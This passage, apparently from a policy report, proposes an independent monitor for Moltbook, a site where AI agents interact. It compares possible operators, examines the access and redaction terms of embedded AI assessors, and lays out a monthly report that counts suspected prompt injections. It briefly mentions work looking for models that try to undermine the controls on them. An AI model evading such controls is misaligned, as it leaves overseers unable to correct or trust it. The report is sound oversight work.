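Private notice before publication makes sense for security holes such as Moltbook's open database, but it risks an open-ended delay. OpenAI's *scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* describes private notice first as the default. Its *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, commits to no strict publication timeline. OpenAI may publish in circumstances such as when the vendor gives permission or when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw. That flexibility is reasonable for a flaw that takes months to repair, but a monitor that followed the same policy could wait indefinitely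 for Meta.

A monitor should therefore set a publication date when it sends the notice. For routine figures, it could give Meta two days to point out errors, with no right to change anything.

### Who could run the monitor?

| Operator | Data it could use | Who could stop publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | server logs, voters' identities, probably deleted posts | Meta | it would be reporting on its own product |
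| University group | public posts, comments and profiles | nobody directly, but Meta could close the API | short grants and few staff |
| Regulator | whatever the law lets it demand | the regulator | slow, and Moltbook is too small for the EU's strongest powers |
| AI safety institute | public data and anything companies agree to share | its government | priorities can change with the government |
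| Outside assessors at Meta | logs and staff, within an agreed scope | Meta, by redacting findings or ending access | they depend on Meta's cooperation |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries think researchers should study. It names Moltbook as a place where agents interact in largely unpredictable ways and calls for field observations of such systems. It treats ecosystem monitoring, or tracking AI systems and their effects across society, as a foundation for coping with AI's harms.

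The contributors acknowledge that determined adversaries can get around most of the methods, and that tracking how people use AI raises problems of privacy and of how to share the results. They also suggest that companies share incident reports, as competing aircraft manufacturers do with accident data. Moltbook would be a good candidate for this kind of sharing, since Meta and the companies behind the agents' models each hold part of the evidence.

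### How well does inside access work?

Outside assessors began working inside two AI companies this autumn. They study the companies' own models rather than Moltbook, but the terms they work under show what a similar team at Meta might get.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

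A company can withhold a lot of evidence even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know what is missing, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest.

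OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their tasks cover much less of the company than an employee can see.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
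- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

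OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, one of the two people who found the DseWiki messages, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

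Von Arx has the stronger case. OpenAI's officials knew about DseWiki for weeks before the public did, and an assessor who can speak freely only to approved employees could easily miss something like that.

Funding is another weak point. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

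*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. That is a serious limit, and a team at Meta would have the same one. But Gyges was writing in September, and METR has since disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, which is some evidence that METR will publish things a company may find awkward.

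A team at Meta would need different terms to produce regular statistics. It would need access for years, because pilots of six weeks or four months are too short to show a trend. Meta could reasonably redact a private message or a trade secret, but it shouldn't be able to redact a count, because a missing month breaks the series and Meta would be most tempted to remove the worst month.

Ideally, a university group would publish the series from public data, with several years of funding from a public body such as an AI safety institute. A second group should run its own collector, so that each can catch gaps in the other's data. Outside assessors could check figures from Meta's logs once or twice a year. If Meta refused to give them access, the university group could still publish most of the report.

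### What would the report look like?

The page below combines remedies for the failures found in the Moltbook studies and in the monitoring of human platforms. Nobody has yet tested these remedies together.

| Line in the monthly report | Definition or content | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | median, lowest and highest day, in UTC | one day of token spam passes for a month of growth |
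| Active agents | agents that posted or commented in the past 30 days | a running total stays high after agents leave |
| Owners | different X accounts that claimed those agents | one person with thousands of agents looks like a crowd |
| Concentration | share of posts, and of comments, from the ten busiest accounts | a few spammers look like a site-wide boom |
| Posts with a comment | share with at least one comment three days after posting, by Moltbook's count | flooded threads inflate the average number of comments |
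| Reciprocity | 2*M* / *L*, leaving out replies to oneself, with and without the busiest 1% of commenters | different formulas and spam accounts produce figures that nobody can compare |
| Suspected prompt injections | number of posts, share of all posts and number of owners, with the share of a random sample that human reviewers confirmed | warnings about attacks count as attacks, or one attacker looks like many |
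| Normal range | the range that contained 95% of days in the past six months | readers mistake chance for a trend |
| Coverage statement | posts stored, as a share of the rise in Moltbook's counter, and comments stored, as a share of Moltbook's counts for the same posts | missing comments look like silence |
| Platform log | dated changes to instruction files, API limits and verification, plus outages | a new rule looks like a change in the agents |
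| Monitor log | dated changes to the collector and detectors, plus corrections | a stricter detector looks like a fall in attacks |
| Cannot show: who decided on a post | the agent, its owner and the platform's instructions can all produce the same text | readers take every post as an agent's own choice |
| Cannot show: whether agents obeyed an attack | the count covers attempts, not damage | a falling rate looks like safety, even if attackers have switched to methods that work better |
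| Cannot show: how many agents read a post | Moltbook publishes votes and comments but not readers | a post with no replies looks harmless |
| Cannot show: what agents do elsewhere | private messages, company systems and other websites are outside the data | readers apply Moltbook's rates to all AI agents |
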